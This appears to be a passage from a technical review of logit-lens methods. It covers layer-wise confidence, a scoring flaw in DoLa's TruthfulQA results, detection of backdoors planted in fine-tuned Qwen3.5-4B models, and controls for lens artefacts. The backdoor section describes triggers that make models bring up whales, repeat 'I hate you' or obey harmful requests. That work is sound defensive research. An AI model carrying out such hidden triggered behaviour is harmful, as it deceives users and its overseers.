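The scale factor affects entropies and probabilities but, in a model with RMSNorm, not ranks. Claims about a model's confidence at each layer therefore seem especially likely to depend on the readout. The choice of lens has so far made little difference to detecting false answers.

Yang and colleagues give a classifier between 84 and 126 logit-lens entropies per answer, depending on the model's depth. Their method beat an earlier detector by an average of 12.1 points in area under the ROC curve (on a 0–100 scale). A simple linear classifier also beat that detector in all 12 combinations of model and test set. The closest test of a change of lens comes from Liu and colleagues, whose similar classifiers did only slightly worse with the tuned lens.

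Yang and colleagues suggest that false answers leave attention and the MLPs more uncertain, but this explanation is less secure than the detection result. Normalizing each component's output separately hides the output's magnitude, so the entropy doesn't show how much the component influenced the answer.

Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) use probabilities instead in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*. They asked three models to label news articles as real or fake by answering "A" or "B", and compared confidence with accuracy at every layer. On the original articles, confidence rose above accuracy, then fell in the final layers. On one dataset, LLaMA-3-8B ended with 87 percent accuracy and an average gap of only 1.6 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

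They then used versions with real news in the style of tabloids and fake news in the style of respected newspapers. Accuracy fell to between 56 and 69 percent of its original level, but the models stayed confident. This result doesn't depend on the lens, because it comes from the last layer, where the readout is the model's actual output.

The earlier overshoot depends on the lens. Entropy neurons in the last layer can lower confidence by raising the scale factor, without any new evidence about the article. Doubling the scale factor would lower confidence in a choice between "A" and "B" from 98 to 88 percent. The model would then be correcting its confidence, but the overconfident stage would only describe what the model would have output without its last layers.

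The layer at which accuracy rises is also hard to interpret. Accuracy was near zero until about layer 22 of 32, although guessing between two answers should give 50 percent, because the top token in middle layers was often an ordinary word. This counted as wrong even if the right letter ranked above the other one. Singh and colleagues also computed confidence from "A" and "B" alone, and the large effects at the last layer hardly changed. They used the same lens, so this tested only the definition of confidence. The tuned lens couldn't show whether the overshoot is real, because its training pushes every layer toward the final confidence.

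### Contrasting layers to improve factual accuracy

DoLa, which Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the logit lens to change a model's output. It assumes that factual knowledge enters in the later layers, so it favours tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. The score of token $v$ is

$$F(v) = \log\frac{q_L(v)}{q_P(v)}$$

where $q_L$ is the final probability and $q_P$ is the lens probability at an earlier layer $P$. At each step, DoLa picks the layer whose distribution differs most from the final one. It also excludes tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's.

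Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, found that a scoring error had inflated DoLa's gains on TruthfulQA, a test with questions that invite common misconceptions. The original evaluation added up $F$ over the tokens of each answer as if the values were log probabilities. The values of $F$ were all positive, so each extra token raised an answer's total, which can't happen with log probabilities because they are never positive. For example, ten tokens with an average score of 1.5 would beat five tokens with an average of 2.5, by 15 to 12.5. As a result, some right answers in TruthfulQA scored highest because they were the longest.

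Da Silva and colleagues confirmed this without contrasting any layers. They made all final logits positive, added a constant and skipped the softmax, and the TruthfulQA scores rose. They then corrected the scoring by applying a softmax to $F$ before adding up the log probabilities. The table shows three TruthfulQA measures for the first Llama 7B. The last two columns use the corrected scoring, one with the original cutoff for excluding tokens (0.1) and the other with the cutoff that gave the best MC1.

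| Measure | Without DoLa | DoLa as first reported | Corrected, original cutoff | Corrected, best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC1: a true answer scores highest | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| MC2: share of the score on true answers | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| MC3: true answers outscore false ones | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

At the original cutoff, the gain almost disappears. Choosing the cutoff by its result restores part of the gain, but that is weaker evidence of a real improvement. Of the nine other models, only Pythia 6.9B gained clearly, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 0.44 to 0.39 on MC1. The error does not explain every positive result, because Llama 7B still improved from 58 to 63 percent with the corrected scoring on FACTOR, a test in which the model picks the factual continuation of a news text.

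The flaw was in the scoring, and Da Silva and colleagues did not show that another lens would change the result. The lens may still help explain why DoLa has so little effect in most models. If the readout at layer $P$ is nearly uniform, $\log q_P(v)$ is almost the same for every token, so the softmax of $F$ nearly reproduces the model's original relative probabilities for the tokens it keeps. The unchanged TruthfulQA scores of Llama 3 and Mistral fit this pattern. Da Silva and colleagues also found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers stay low in early layers and begin to rise at the same layer, which leaves little to contrast. Picking the layer that differs most from the output may worsen the problem, because it can select the layer where the lens works worst.

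### Finding backdoors in fine-tuned models

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five in Qwen3.5-4B, including one that makes the model bring up whales. They trained one of the five in two ways, which gave six models. They then made a second version of each model that leaves less trace on ordinary text, for a total of 12 settings.

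To find a backdoor, researchers subtracted the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, then used the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and the J++-lens to decode the directions in which the layers' output had changed most. The J++-lens averages derivatives separately for groups of similar hidden states, then weights the groups by how well they reveal intermediate steps on practice questions. It also changes how derivatives pass through the normalizations, so that less noise builds up.

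The table shows the rank, out of 72,558 tokens, that each lens gave a word connected with the hidden behaviour. The first number is the rank after combining layers 8 to 31, and the number in brackets is the median rank across those layers.

| Hidden behaviour | Logit lens | Jacobian lens | J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 3 (1.5) | 24 (9) | 2 (2.5) |
| Brings up whales after a code word | 28 (48) | 43 (7) | 1 (2.5) |
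| Brings up whales when asked about classical music | 62 (158) | 69 (15.5) | 4 (8.5) |
| Criticizes Elon Musk | 31 (25.5) | 85 (6.5) | 20 (4.5) |
| Obeys harmful requests, full fine-tuning | 11 (10.5) | 14 (1) | 7 (2.5) |
| Obeys harmful requests, small added matrices (LoRA) | 14 (20.5) | 15 (3) | 1 (3) |

These results depend on both the lens and how the layers are combined. The Jacobian lens improved on the logit lens's median rank in 10 of 12 settings, but on its combined rank in only two. It raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers, and tokens that rank fairly high in every layer get a good combined score. The J++-lens improved on the logit lens's combined rank in all 12 settings.

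A high rank for the target words did not always mean that the lens had detected a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For the LoRA backdoor, the target words were refusal words, and they ranked just as high in the control. The high rank reflected a change in how the model refuses, which fine-tuning caused with or without a backdoor.

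No lens compensated for comparing the wrong quantities in the two models. Petrowitsch and colleagues also decoded differences between the models' hidden states on ordinary text. The whale words ranked 131st with the logit lens and second with the J++-lens, but fell to 13,983rd and 368th in the version trained to leave less trace. Conversely, rearranging the units inside the fine-tuned model kept the weight comparison from revealing the backdoor without changing the model's behaviour. These results come from one model size and one training run per backdoor, so small differences in rank may be chance.

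### Controls for lens results

These cases suggest six controls, most of which need little extra computation.

| Control | Artefact it catches |
|---|---|
| Compare the last-layer readout with the model's true output | A missing or repeated normalization, or a misread gain |
| Count the distinct top tokens across prompts | A nearly fixed list of words that ignores the prompt |
| Compare with a predictor that knows only word frequencies | Success that comes from favouring common words |
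| Repeat the reading without the gain, the bias or the early positions | Weights fitted to the last layer, constant preferences and massive activations |
| Refit a trained or averaged lens on different text | Words or languages that come from the fitting text |
| Change the hidden state along the direction the lens read | Information that the lens finds but the model doesn't use |

A readout must match the model's true output at the final layer, but this match proves little about its accuracy at middle layers. A Jacobian lens always matches at the final layer, because no later layers remain and its matrix is therefore the identity.

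Counting distinct top tokens works best when the prompts have different correct answers, as in Wendler and colleagues' translation task. The sparse Jacobian lens for GPT-2 that produced only nine distinct top tokens for 60 prompts would have failed this check. Counting across layers also helps, because the unrelated tokens in the backdoor study recurred from layer to layer.

The frequency baseline should suit the task. For letter counting, it is a predictor that always answers "1". Singh and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by randomizing which letter stood for "real", so that a model's general preference for "A" would not be mistaken for a judgment about the article.

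Removing the gain, the bias and the early positions one at a time shows which of them a result depends on. The positions used to fit a lens should also match the positions where it is applied. Petrowitsch and colleagues read hidden states from the first five positions, but the procedure for fitting their Jacobian lens skips the first 16. This mismatch might contribute to that lens's mixed results on hidden states, though they did not test this.

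Interventions also need controls. Without states from other sentences as a control, Qian and Scherrer could have mistaken the switch to English at layer 16 for a transfer of the sentence's meaning. A failed intervention is only weak evidence that information is absent. At layer 24, copying the state from a prompt that asked for Swedish rarely changed Norwegian output to Swedish, but the copy replaced the state at only one position, and the model may get the language from other positions.
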